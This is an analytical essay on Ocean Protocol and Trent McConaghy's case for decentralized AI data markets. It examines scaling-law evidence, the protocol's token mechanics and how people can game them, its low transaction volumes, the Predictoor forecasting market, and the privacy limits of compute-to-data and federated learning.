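# Trent McConaghy's Ocean Protocol and the Case for Decentralized AI Data

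## McConaghy's argument for an open market in AI data

Ocean Protocol is a blockchain project for sharing and selling the data companies use to train artificial intelligence. The engineer Trent McConaghy co-founded it in 2017, after two decades in AI. According to CoinDesk's profile *Trent McConaghy*, he started with research for Canada's defence department in 1997, then helped found two companies that applied AI to chip design. These were Analog Design Automation (1999), which Synopsys bought, and Solido Design Automation (2004), which Siemens later acquired, according to Web3 Summit's *Trent McConaghy*. In 2013 he turned to blockchains with ascribe, a service for registering digital art on Bitcoin, followed by BigchainDB, a database with some of a blockchain's properties.

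A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep so that no single party can rewrite it. A token is a unit of value, or a right, that the ledger tracks. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers tokens according to fixed rules. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps its money and rules in smart contracts. McConaghy calls a system "decentralized" when it has no single point of failure or control and, ideally, anyone can take part without permission.

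In May 2017 the Toyota Research Institute (2017) announced that BigchainDB was building an exchange for driving data. Chris Ballinger, the institute's chief financial officer, thought that safe self-driving cars might need data from hundreds of billions of miles of driving, and hoped that carmakers, fleets and drivers would pool what they had. McConaghy's team produced a prototype. Earlier that year the head of DEX, a Singapore data marketplace, had also approached McConaghy because customers' worries about who controlled the data had stalled its growth. McConaghy and his partners first planned a single decentralized marketplace, but settled on a common network, which they called Ocean, where other people could build thousands of marketplaces.

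### The argument in five steps

McConaghy made his case in *From AI to Blockchain to Data* (2017), an essay that the news site Brave New Coin carried. He extended it in conversation with Jim Rutt, an investor who had chaired his first company, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 13*. Taken together, the essay and the interview yield five premises:

1. More data makes AI more accurate, and does so more reliably than better algorithms.
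2. A few firms have both the data and the skill to use it, and their data keeps competitors out.
3. Many other companies have useful data that they cannot exploit, while AI startups have the skill and lack the data.
4. A neutral market would connect the two groups.
5. Equal access to data would spread the power and wealth that AI creates.

McConaghy told Rutt that AI researchers discovered in the mid-2000s, somewhat to their embarrassment, that they could improve accuracy by using more data. A doctoral student might once have spent four years improving an algorithm, but now a company could buy ten, a hundred or a thousand times more data and cut the error rate from 20 percent to 10, then 5, 1 and finally 0.1 percent. He offered the figures as an illustration, without a source.

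His usual examples of firms with both ingredients are Google and Facebook. "Their moat is data, not AI algorithms," he wrote in the essay. His worry was political as well as commercial, and he told Rutt that a fair election should not have to depend on Facebook improving its algorithms. In the abstract of a conference talk, McConaghy (2018) said more mildly that the small number of organizations with both ingredients benefit most from AI.

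McConaghy's evidence for the mismatch between companies with data and startups without it came mostly from what he had seen in business. He told the International Business Times that large enterprises leave data idle because they do not know how to price it or how to handle privacy. In its slides, Ocean Protocol (2018) promised to connect more than a thousand enterprises with more than a thousand AI startups. The carmakers were his best example, since no single manufacturer could drive enough miles. (McConaghy remembered Toyota's target as 500 million miles, far below Ballinger's figure, though the company expected even that to take a couple of decades.) He did not expect rivals to "hug and sing Kumbaya" and hand over their data, so he thought they would need a place to trade it.

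That place had to be neutral, and the trouble at DEX suggested why. McConaghy modeled Ocean on Sabre, the database behind much airline booking, on which many travel businesses depend. Ocean would play a similar role for data, but nobody would own Ocean. The evidence for this step of the argument is thin: one struggling marketplace, whose chief executive became a partner in the project, and a prototype from Toyota. Toyota concluded that it could not take the prototype further alone, and Ballinger left to set up an industry consortium, MOBI, to continue the work.

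McConaghy also argued by analogy with Bitcoin. He told Rutt that before Bitcoin, money moved through a closed, opaque system in which a handful of people made the decisions. Bitcoin arrived soon after the 2008 financial crisis and introduced a system that anyone could join and inspect. Data is now in a similarly closed economy, he argued, and Ocean is supposed to open it. Bitcoin pays tokens to the people whose computers secure its ledger, and Ocean would likewise pay tokens to people who supply data that others find useful. The analogy has limits, because Bitcoin's ledger contains everything needed to check a payment, whereas a dataset is stored off-chain on ordinary machines. The ledger can record who claims to own the dataset, but it cannot show that the data is accurate or prevent a buyer from copying it.

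In the essay, McConaghy claims that a data marketplace spreads the advantages of data and AI, "in turn spreading power and wealth". He was more careful with Rutt, saying that Ocean would equalize opportunity, but that what people made of it was up to them and beyond Ocean's control. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it could be true even if Google took most of the gains.

### What ten times more data buys

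Researchers have since measured how accuracy depends on data, at least for language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, varying both the size of the model and the amount of text. They recorded each model's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the word or word fragment (the "token") that actually comes next. One formula summarized the results:

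$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so training a model of fixed size on ten times as much data takes ten times as much computation.

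The formula is no longer current, and its constants had to be corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and found that the fitted curve did not match them. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The new values were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The best-known advice, to use about 20 tokens per parameter, still held after the correction. It also held in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which tested it against discrepancies of up to 15.2 percent in the models' reported sizes.

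The table applies the corrected constants to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice, and to two ways of using ten times as much computation.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| Same model, ten times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.931 |
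| Larger model, about three times the data | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 |

Ten times more text lowers the loss by about 2 percent (about 3.6 percent with DeepMind's own unrounded constants). The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.5 percent. The part of the loss above the floor E, which is all that training can remove, falls by 27 percent, far less than the repeated halvings in McConaghy's illustration. Even an unlimited supply of text would lower Chinchilla's loss by less than 4 percent. A developer who could afford the extra computation would do slightly better by enlarging the model and buying only three times the data. These figures are extrapolations, since most of the models used to fit the formula were trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

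Small differences in loss can matter a good deal, however. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used the same computing budget as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. The corrected formula predicts a difference in loss of only 1.3 percent between the two. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, so the additional data may not explain the whole gain. On this evidence, McConaghy was right that the field undervalued data. Developers had been making models larger while still training them on around 300 billion tokens of text.

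But DeepMind did not have to buy the extra text. Chinchilla's training run used about a fifth of the company's news collection and an eighth of its computer code, although it went through the much smaller Wikipedia more than three times. Most of the data was already available, but someone had to realize that the computation was worth paying for and then pay for it.

The formula also describes only the effect of adding text of a broadly similar kind, a limit that matters for Ocean. A hospital's scans or a carmaker's crash recordings are unlike anything on the public web, and the first million examples of something new may be worth far more than another trillion words of familiar text. Besiroglu and colleagues point to related work in which better data changed the best balance between tokens and parameters. The premise is therefore strongest for specialized data, which Toyota was looking for,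 and weakest for general text.

### Data or computing power

If accuracy depends on both data and computation, lack of access to either could keep competitors out. McConaghy identified data as the barrier, but most of the recent evidence suggests that it is the cost of computation.

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on such firms for nearly all of their computing power. These two developers fit McConaghy's account poorly, because neither began with a search engine or a social network full of user data, and both became leading developers using other companies' machines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies the capital that advanced models require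 as the most immediate source of concentration. It describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more data centres.

Computing power, at least, can be rented. By another Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. A startup can therefore rent the same chips as OpenAI if it can afford them.

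The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, describes an advantage broader than data. According to *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of Brennan, Kak and Myers West's *Artificial Power* (2025), the big cloud companies lead in computing power, data, talent and paths to market. Cheaper models do not obviously weaken that lead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that took far less computation to train, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. A firm that already has the products and the customers gains when one of its inputs gets cheaper, and presumably the same would be true of data.

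There is still a serious case that data is becoming the barrier again. In 2024, forecasters were worried by how fast language models were consuming the public web, and Epoch AI asked whether training text could become the main bottleneck. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, whose projection Silicon Canals reports, expected training sets to match the whole stock of public human text in size between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers have since increased demand by training small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to the lower cost of running a small model afterwards. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027. If public text runs short, the remaining data is private, and McConaghy's premise would describe the coming decade better than the last one.

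Villalobos and colleagues also list ways around the shortage, including synthetic data, or data generated by models. In 2024 Fortune still described such data as less reliable than human writing. But the AI Now chapter reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's models. If that is right, a rival can gain some of the value of a company's data by training on its model's answers, without seeing the data itself.

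Open-weight models are a second way for a startup to get around a lack of data. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a startup can adapt a finished model without collecting a large training set. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40 and 60 percent of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, and among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8. Downloads are a rough measure and cover only the open part of the field, but within that part power shifted substantially without any market in data. Over the same period, models that disclosed whether their training data was available fell from 79.3 percent of downloads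 in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Open-weight releases spread the models rather than the data behind them, so a startup that needs to check or improve on that data is no better off than in 2017.

### Would an open market spread power?

Google can buy data in an open market too, and recent deals show that large AI companies tend to be the buyers with money. Fortune reported that by 2024 OpenAI and Google were paying for steady access to Reddit's forums and to news archives. A blockchain that lets anyone buy does not favour poorer bidders, and a seller who wants the best price may well prefer a richer one.

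McConaghy could answer this better than he seems to have done by pointing out that data does not get used up. Unless the seller grants exclusive rights, a startup and a giant can both buy the same dataset, and the startup gains more from it because it has less data to begin with and returns diminish. Diminishing returns therefore support his last premise, although they count against his first. Suppose each trains a model of Chinchilla's size, the startup on 100 billion tokens and the giant on 10 trillion, and both then buy the same further trillion. Using the corrected constants, the startup's loss falls by about 0.115 and the giant's by about 0.001, which closes the gap between them by about 70 percent.

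However, the startup's computing bill has gone up elevenfold, while the giant's has risen by a tenth, and the giant may own the data centre. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that even where code or models are open, limited access to computing power leaves influence with a small set of actors. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) concludes more generally that public access guarantees neither democratization nor a redistribution of power. Both works concern open AI in general and neither tests a data market, but their reasoning also applies here, because a dataset is worth little to someone who cannot afford to train on it. McConaghy already concedes much of this by distinguishing opportunity from benefit. His essay's promise about power and wealth therefore does not hold, at least as a prediction of what access to data would do by itself.

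*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), which analyzes why large AI firms give things away, is more hopeful. It argues that openness may help smaller firms learn and catch up, and that competition between the leaders produces spillovers for everyone else, even though the leaders stay powerful.

The best reply on McConaghy's behalf is to focus on data that no large technology firm has, such as hospitals' patient records, manufacturers' test results and carmakers' years of sensor logs, and to give up on redistributing what Google already has. He told the International Business Times that drug designers work with relatively little data, and mentioned a project on Parkinson's disease. He told Rutt that private data is the most valuable kind. Large firms cannot scrape it, and the law or a wary owner may prevent them from buying it. A startup with access to it would have something that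 computing power cannot supply. According to the AI Now chapter, even Microsoft now advises its customers that models are becoming a commodity and that they should concentrate on combining them with their own data.

I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, though it changes who benefits.

The owners of the data would gain first, and owners such as carmakers and hospital groups are not have-nots. Startups would gain next, if the owners agreed to sell to them on terms they could afford. Google could still seek data from the same hospital, and it would have the advantage of its own data centres. Owners might not sell at all, because a buyer who has downloaded patient records can keep copying them. Ocean's designers ran into this problem early and responded by leaving the data where it was and sending the algorithm to it.

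## How an Ocean data market works and how much it is used

Ocean handles a sale in much the same way whether the buyer downloads a file or sends an algorithm to it. The download is the simpler case. In the example from Ocean Protocol's *Data NFTs and Datatokens*, Alice owns a dataset and Bob wants to use it. Alice can keep the file wherever she already has it, on Google Drive or a home server for instance, as long as it has a web address. The sale then runs as follows:

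1. Alice calls a smart contract that creates a data NFT, a unique token representing the copyright or exclusive licence to the dataset. She can later transfer this token, and the base rights with it, to someone else.
2. Through the data NFT she issues datatokens, interchangeable tokens that each work as a licence to use the data. She may issue several kinds, one for a day's access and another for a week's.
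3. She sets a fixed price, or chooses to give the datatokens away.
4. Bob buys one datatoken and sends it to the Provider, a program that runs on an ordinary server.
5. The Provider reads the file's encrypted address from the blockchain, decrypts it and sends Bob the file.

The Ocean Protocol whitepaper (2022) compares the data NFT to a master tape and the datatoken to a CD. Before spring 2022 Ocean had only datatokens, so an owner could not sell the base rights or offer both one-day and one-month licences to the same dataset.

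The blockchain records who holds the tokens, what permissions and licences go with them, and every transfer. It also stores the dataset's address and description, both encrypted. These records cannot be used to verify the file itself, Alice's claim to the copyright, or whether the Provider sent the file after taking Bob's datatoken. Alice could also replace the file after listing it, unless she uses an address computed from the file's contents. If someone else runs the Provider for her, they hold the key to the address.

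*DEXO* (Li, Alom and colleagues, 2025) compares Ocean with other exchanges and criticizes it for lacking a technical check on where data comes from and a "fair exchange", which would let buyers recover their money if the data fell short of what the seller promised. Other designs, such as FairSwap, do offer fair exchange. In FairSwap, the seller sends encrypted data, the buyer locks the payment in a smart contract, and the seller must publish the decryption key to collect it. A buyer who then finds the wrong data can prove this to the contract. In Ocean, the buyer hands over the datatoken first and has to trust the Provider.

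### Paying people to find good data

McConaghy did not expect sales alone to fill the market. He told The Jim Rutt Show that blockchains are "incentive machines", and his model was Bitcoin's payments to the people who secure its ledger. About every ten minutes, one of them received 12.5 new bitcoins (the amount at the time), and each person's chance of winning was proportional to the computing power they contributed. McConaghy concluded that Bitcoin has an objective function, a quantity that an optimizer tries to maximize. Bitcoin's is security, measured by the computing power that people devote to it. He then asked what else a network could pay people to increase.

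For Ocean, he chose the supply of relevant data. Ocean Protocol's 2018 slides proposed issuing new tokens to publishers and to curators, who would pick out good datasets by staking tokens on them. The slides also set a more ambitious goal, a "data commons" of free datasets whose owners would earn tokens from the network instead of money from buyers.

Under the reward rule in Ocean's 2018 technical whitepaper, a person's expected reward from one dataset was

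$$E[R] \propto \log_{10}(S) \times \log_{10}(D) \times T \times r$$

S is the number of tokens the person has staked on the dataset, D is the number of times people download it in a given period, and T is the number of tokens the network issues in that period. The last factor, r, is the person's download ratio, which compares the data they have served to others with the data they have taken. Staking on a dataset is therefore a bet that people will download it often.

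At 100 downloads, a stake of 1,000 tokens scores 3 × 2 = 6 and a stake of 10,000 scores 4 × 2 = 8, leaving T and r aside. A stake ten times larger raises the reward by only a third, which stops the richest stakers from taking nearly everything. But the logarithm also rewards splitting a stake across several accounts. Ten accounts with 1,000 tokens each score a total of 60, against 8 for one account with all 10,000. Downloads are also easy to fake. A staker can double the reward by downloading a dataset enough times to raise the count from 10 to 100. The download ratio penalizes an account that downloads more than it serves, but the staker can avoid this by downloading from a second account.

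The analogy with Bitcoin has a serious weakness. A download proves only that somebody fetched a file, whereas a miner has to show proof of computation, which takes electricity to produce and which anyone can check.

In autumn 2020, Ocean tried a different scheme, in which a dataset could have its own pool of OCEAN and that dataset's datatokens. The balance between the two set the price automatically. People staked on the dataset by adding tokens to its pool. According to Cryptonewz (2020), a larger stake was supposed to mean that the dataset was more likely to be good. In *Edge Computing meets Web3*, McConaghy (2021) presented this automatic pricing of data as a first.

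Publishers could create more datatokens whenever they liked. Suppose a simple pool holds 1,000 OCEAN and 100 datatokens and keeps the product of the two balances constant. A publisher who created another 900 datatokens and sold them to the pool would receive 900 OCEAN. The stakers would be left with 100 OCEAN and 1,000 datatokens that perhaps nobody wants.

In the critical review *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) warns that early or coordinated actors can manipulate Ocean's curation. Someone who buys into a pool early gains when others follow, whether or not the data is good, and a group that stakes together can make a poor dataset look popular.

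By September 2022, the whitepaper described only fixed prices on Ocean Market, the project's own marketplace. It also described a third reward scheme, in which holders locked up OCEAN for veOCEAN, which carried votes in Ocean's DAO, and allocated it to datasets. They earned rewards for locking their tokens, and more if they chose datasets on which buyers spent a lot. A publisher could inflate that spending by buying her own dataset, because she got the payment back minus fees. Ocean Protocol described its own share of marketplace revenue as a "tiny fraction", so fake purchases might not have cost much. They would have been profitable whenever the extra reward exceeded the fees.

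### Six transactions a day

Datatoken transactions are public, so outsiders can count them, which is rarely possible with a private data marketplace. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues, 2025) compares a simulated market with 6,826 real Ocean transactions from 30 May 2022 to 20 June 2025, or about six a day. Three of the five researchers work for Toyota, the carmaker behind the 2017 prototype.

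The count comes from Ocean's "subgraph", a searchable index of activity in its smart contracts, and the researchers do not say which blockchains the index covered. Ocean has put its contracts on Ethereum, Polygon, Moonriver and Optimism, among others, so the true total may be higher. The period begins at about the time Ocean introduced data NFTs, so it leaves out most of the trade in the pools. The researchers also do not separate ordinary datasets from Predictoor, a market for price predictions that Ocean launched in 2023. Some of the 6,826 may also be free downloads or publishers' purchases of their own data.

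Even several times this number would be small for a network meant to connect thousands of enterprises and AI startups. Trade was also concentrated. Some buyers made over 500 purchases each, so any two of them accounted for more than a seventh of the total. Sashihara and colleagues found that buyers and sellers had an average of 3.02 trading links each. Since every transaction links two accounts, this implies that at most about 4,500 accounts, buyers and sellers combined, traded in three years. The number of people may be smaller, because one person can hold several accounts.

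Ocean's own figures are far larger, but they measure other things. In its mid-2025 update, Ocean Protocol (2025) reported that people in more than 70 countries had installed 1.4 million Ocean Nodes, programs that offer a computer's processing power to the network. It also reported a total volume of $2 billion for Predictoor, but gave no figure for data sales. The number of nodes is weak evidence of demand, because Ocean rewarded people for running them, and the same update listed paid computing jobs as a goal for the second half of the year.

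### Why so few people buy

Companies do pay for data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academics and blockchain developers, cites an estimate that the data-broker market exceeded $270 billion in 2024. It is unclear why so little of this business reaches Ocean.

One reason is that buyers cannot judge a dataset before they see it. Economists know this problem from the used car market, where buyers who cannot tell a good car from a "lemon" offer a low price, and owners of good cars then decline to sell. A seller of data can offer a sample, but Allen and colleagues point out that the sample is useful in itself. Unlike a test drive, a few thousand free rows of data may be all a buyer needs. Staking was meant to give buyers a signal of quality, but people could easily manipulate it.

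Resale is a second obstacle. Ocean Protocol argues in its whitepaper that datatokens solve the "double-spend" problem for access to data, because a buyer could share a password with friends but cannot spend the same datatoken twice. The buyer can still send them the file, however. Copyright offers limited help because resold data is harder to recognize than a pirated song. A reseller can split a dataset, alter it and mix it with other data without making it much less useful.

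Ocean also has to compete with free data. Mafrur found that many offerings on Ocean and similar networks differ little from what people can get on public sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. Customers need a crypto wallet and tokens before they can buy, which puts off many businesses. Data owners see little point in listing where nobody shops, which leaves buyers with little worth buying and no reason to visit. Ocean's rewards were meant to break this deadlock by paying for supply before there was demand. But they could pay only for what the network could measure, and stakes and downloads were poor measures of whether anyone needed the data.

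Conventional marketplaces face most of these problems too, but a central operator can inspect a dataset, price it to match and limit how many customers see it. Allen and colleagues find it unclear what decentralization adds to existing data markets beyond a way to pay. Most decentralized markets either let a central body set prices or leave pricing to the sellers, and conventional markets already do both. Allen and colleagues are more hopeful about the future, partly because no company yet dominates the market in AI data. If one protocol with public rules became the standard, sellers could compete on it without a single owner raising the fees. McConaghy wanted something close to this from Ocean. The argument could still be right even though Ocean handles six transactions a day, but it assumes that buyers and sellers have already joined.

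### From datasets to predictions

Ocean's core team eventually split into three groups to test different "traction hypotheses", according to Digital Money Box's *Predictoor*. One of these experiments, also called Predictoor, became McConaghy's main interest. "Predictions are the most valuable data," he writes in his profile at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies.

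*Introducing Prediction Feeds* begins with forecasts of sea level in Miami that proved too optimistic because they underestimated how fast the ice was melting. McConaghy argues that good forecasts are very valuable in farming, property, logistics and finance, yet forecasters rarely face a penalty for being wrong. He wanted to make them stake money on every prediction, and hoped for more than 10,000 continuous streams of forecasts. He distinguishes these from prediction markets, which usually deal with one-off questions such as who will win an election.

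Ocean's first feeds covered the prices of ten cryptocurrencies. Forecasters, whom Ocean calls "predictoors", predict whether each price will be higher or lower in five minutes and stake tokens on their predictions. A smart contract combines the predictions, and traders who have bought the feed see the result. The contract runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that uses secure hardware to hide the predictions from everyone else. After the five minutes, a separate program reports what the price did, and the forecasters who were right divide the stakes of those who were wrong in proportion to their own. If Ann stakes 60 tokens on a rise, Ben 40 on a rise and Carl 50 on a fall, and the price rises, Ann takes 30 of Carl's tokens and Ben takes 20. Successful forecasters also share the income from traders.

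Selling short-term predictions avoids several of the problems that held back Ocean's data market. Buyers can check a feed's record against actual prices within a day. Reselling a prediction is hardly worthwhile, since a five-minute forecast is useless after five minutes. Forecasters who submit bad predictions lose money.

Dividing up stakes only moves money between forecasters, so new money has to come from traders or subsidies. At launch, Ocean planned subsidies of 37,000 OCEAN a week, then worth about $10,000. Traders will pay only if they can profit from the feed after trading costs, but the sample results in McConaghy's slides left out exchange fees. In mid-2025, almost two years after the launch, Ocean reported that some trading bots were "finally turning profitable".

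Ocean's update does not make clear whether the $2 billion volume counts every stake in every round. If it does, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a few people staking the same tokens repeatedly could produce it. About 175,000 five-minute rounds took place between the launch in October 2023 and June 2025, so stakes averaging just over $11,000 per round across all the feeds would total $2 billion.

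McConaghy's claim about the value of predictions is hard to assess in general, because a forecast is worth only as much as the decision it improves. A reliable forecast of flooding in Miami could be worth billions. But Predictoor works best when the outcome is known quickly, and few people would lock up a stake until 2050 on a forecast of that year's sea level. Predictoor also does little for the startups in McConaghy's original argument, because a company that needs hospital scans to train a model cannot use Bitcoin forecasts instead.

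### What Ocean offers in 2026

Ocean has since moved towards selling computing power, and its documentation now describes Ocean Protocol as a "decentralized data & compute protocol". Data NFTs, datatokens and compute-to-data are still part of its core technology. A group of 12 organizations backs Ocean Enterprise, a version for businesses that is designed to comply with regulations. Ocean planned to release it in the third quarter of 2025.

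The newest product came out of Ocean Nodes. After the 1.4 million installations, Ocean Protocol asked for 15 volunteers to test a network for renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Ocean Network (2026) announced a public beta in March and promised that developers could run code on other people's machines without managing them.

This change of direction is sensible if computing power keeps more competitors out of AI than data does, as the evidence on the largest developers suggests. It also puts Ocean in competition with the big cloud companies. One partner, NetMind, was to bring 2,000 GPUs to Ocean's nodes, but training a large model can take tens of thousands working in parallel. Allen and colleagues think decentralized networks are better suited to running finished models on jobs that can wait, such as reviewing documents or summarizing meetings.

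## Compute-to-data: running the algorithm where the data is held

Compute-to-data sends the buyer's algorithm to the data and returns only the result. McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show that his team had also considered two kinds of encrypted computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none has access to all the inputs. McConaghy thought both were two to four years from being ready. Even then, a company would have to release its encrypted data and hope the cryptography held, and he expected most companies to feel safer keeping the data behind their own firewalls. Ocean Protocol (2020) instead released compute-to-data in May 2020.

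McConaghy gave another reason in ZDNet's *Compute to data*, an interview by a writer who held OCEAN tokens. In his view, companies such as 23andMe and Facebook had broken their promises about people's data. A firm that can profit from breaking a promise may well do so, and he wanted to replace the motto "don't be evil" with a system that "can't be evil". How close compute-to-data comes to this depends largely on who controls the computer that runs the algorithm.

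### One job, step by step

Suppose that Alice now manages a hospital's records and Bob wants to train a model on them. Ocean Protocol's *Workflow* divides a job into 36 steps, which come down to six:

1. Alice lists the records for computation only. No algorithm may run on them until she allows it. According to Ocean Protocol's *Datasets & Algorithms*, she can approve particular algorithms, approve every algorithm in a marketplace, or accept any code that buyers submit, the option "most prone to data escape". She has to trust whatever code she lets in.
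2. Bob chooses an approved algorithm and pays for it, for access to the records (with datatokens) and for computing time. He has to trust Alice's description of the records, because he will never see them.
3. The Provider, which also handles downloads, checks on the blockchain that Bob has paid. As with a download, Alice has to trust whoever runs the Provider or run it herself.
4. The host, meaning whoever runs the computers, starts an isolated container, a closed-off workspace, and copies the records and the algorithm into it. Alice has to trust the host with her records, and Bob has to trust it with his algorithm if he wants to keep that secret.
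5. The host runs the algorithm and stops it if it exceeds a time limit. Bob has to trust that the host used the right code and the right records.
6. The host saves the results and logs for Bob, then deletes the container and the copy of the records. Alice has to trust that it really deletes them, and that nothing private is in the results or the logs.

Alice has to trust fewer people if she is also the host. But Ocean Protocol's *Architecture* also allows a cloud company to own the computers, and then the records leave the hospital. Ocean Network rents the GPUs for its 2026 beta from Aethir, and any dataset a job uses on those machines must first be copied to them. Containers isolate jobs from each other, but the machine's administrator can normally read everything inside them. "Can't be evil" therefore describes Bob and the marketplace better than the host.

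The host also takes on the computing. McConaghy told ZDNet that the total work stays the same and that bandwidth costs fall, since the host only has to send the trained model. A job's speed then depends on the host's machines, and a hospital that wants to sell access to its data has to own or rent enough of them.

### What the output can reveal

Alice and Bob need three things from a job: the raw data stays with Alice, the output reveals nothing private, and the host runs the computation correctly. Moving the algorithm to the data ensures only the first.

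At the launch, McConaghy said that the computation was "sufficiently aggregating or anonymizing that the privacy risk is minimized". Ocean Protocol's current introduction, *Compute to data*, gives the example of an algorithm that calculates the average age of a hospital's patients and reveals nothing else. The project says in its whitepaper that a simple average combines the data enough to avoid leaking personal information.

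Averages can reveal an individual's data if the buyer can choose whom to include. Suppose ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and nine of them earn 49,000 on average. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the nine to 441,000, so the tenth employee earns 59,000. The buyer can work this out from two harmless-looking averages, even though the raw data never moved.

A trained model can reveal much more. Secret Network, a blockchain project that uses secure hardware, described the danger in a joint post with Ocean. A decision tree sorts records through a series of questions. If training continues until every branch ends in a single patient, the tree contains a description of each patient, and Bob receives the tree as his result. A neural network with many parameters and few training examples can memorize its data in a similar way.

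Bob might also cheat. The joint post describes a script that imports "sk_learn", a fake version of the "sklearn" software library that does the same work but secretly copies the data. An owner who lacks the time or skill to find such tricks has to rely on an outside expert. The whitepaper proposes a market in vetted algorithms, where the amount people stake on an algorithm would signal how far to trust it, but these stakes are as easy to manipulate as stakes on datasets.

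Cutting the container off from the internet would help. AgrospAI, a platform at the University of Lleida that runs Ocean-style jobs, tells developers that an algorithm can communicate with the outside only through one set of folders. But one of those folders is for passwords to external services, which an algorithm could use only with a network connection.

McConaghy warned Rutt that a skilled engineer could extract personal information from a detailed enough model. He proposed keeping such a model from buyers and limiting each buyer to a few queries a day. The limit slows an attacker down, but the salary calculation takes only two queries. At five queries a day, Bob can make more than 1,800 in a year, and he can get more by opening extra accounts.

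Differential privacy offers a firmer limit. The host adds random noise to each answer, so that no single person's record can change the probability of any answer by much. A randomized calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, changing one record can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely.

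If all salaries lie between 0 and 100,000, changing one of ten salaries moves the average by at most 10,000. The standard method for reaching ε = 1 then adds noise that averages 10,000 in size. If the host protects both averages this way, the attacker's estimate of the tenth salary is off by about 150,000 on average, which makes it useless. An honest buyer also gets a poor answer, but only because the group is so small. For a company with 10,000 employees, the noise averages 10 in size.

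The ε values of successive answers add up, so two answers at ε = 1 give a total of 2. The host can therefore set a budget for the whole life of the dataset, whereas McConaghy's limit resets daily. The budget has to cover all buyers together, because they could pool their answers.

In a variant of this idea in Ocean's whitepaper, the owner adds noise to the dataset itself and lets the buyer download it. The privacy blogger Ted explains that adding noise to every data point greatly reduces accuracy. Another variant replaces each value with a hash, a code calculated from the value. The whitepaper is wrong that this "naturally anonymizes the data", because anyone can calculate the hashes of all ages from 0 to 120 and look for matches, unless the owner mixes a secret key into the calculation.

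### Federated learning and the three layers

Leaks from models also complicate McConaghy's plan to train one model on the data of several carmakers. He wanted to use federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own data and sends an "orchestrator" only the changes to the model's parameters. The orchestrator then combines the changes.

McConaghy credited Google with pioneering the method, but told Rutt that Google had decentralized only one of three layers, the data, which stays on people's phones or in companies' own systems. Google still runs the orchestration and keeps the final model, and could extract personal information through either. McConaghy argued that Ocean had to decentralize all three layers.

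Rutt asked where the model would be during training, and whether BMW's model would have to go to Daimler. McConaghy said no, because a dishonest engineer at Daimler could extract information about BMW's data from it. Instead, he said, Daimler would calculate an update where its own data was held and send that update to a shared model elsewhere. Rutt objected that Daimler would need a copy of the network to calculate the update.

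Rutt was right, at least about standard federated learning. In each round the orchestrator sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to every company. Company k trains from that starting point on its own $n_k$ examples and returns new parameters, $w^{k}_{t+1}$. The orchestrator then takes an average, weighted by each company's share of the n examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

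The current model has to be sent to Daimler because the right change depends on the model's current parameters. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts y by multiplying x by w. Given a data point where x is 1 and y is 3, training should raise w if it is 0 and lower it if it is 5. Daimler cannot tell whether to raise or lower w without knowing its current value.

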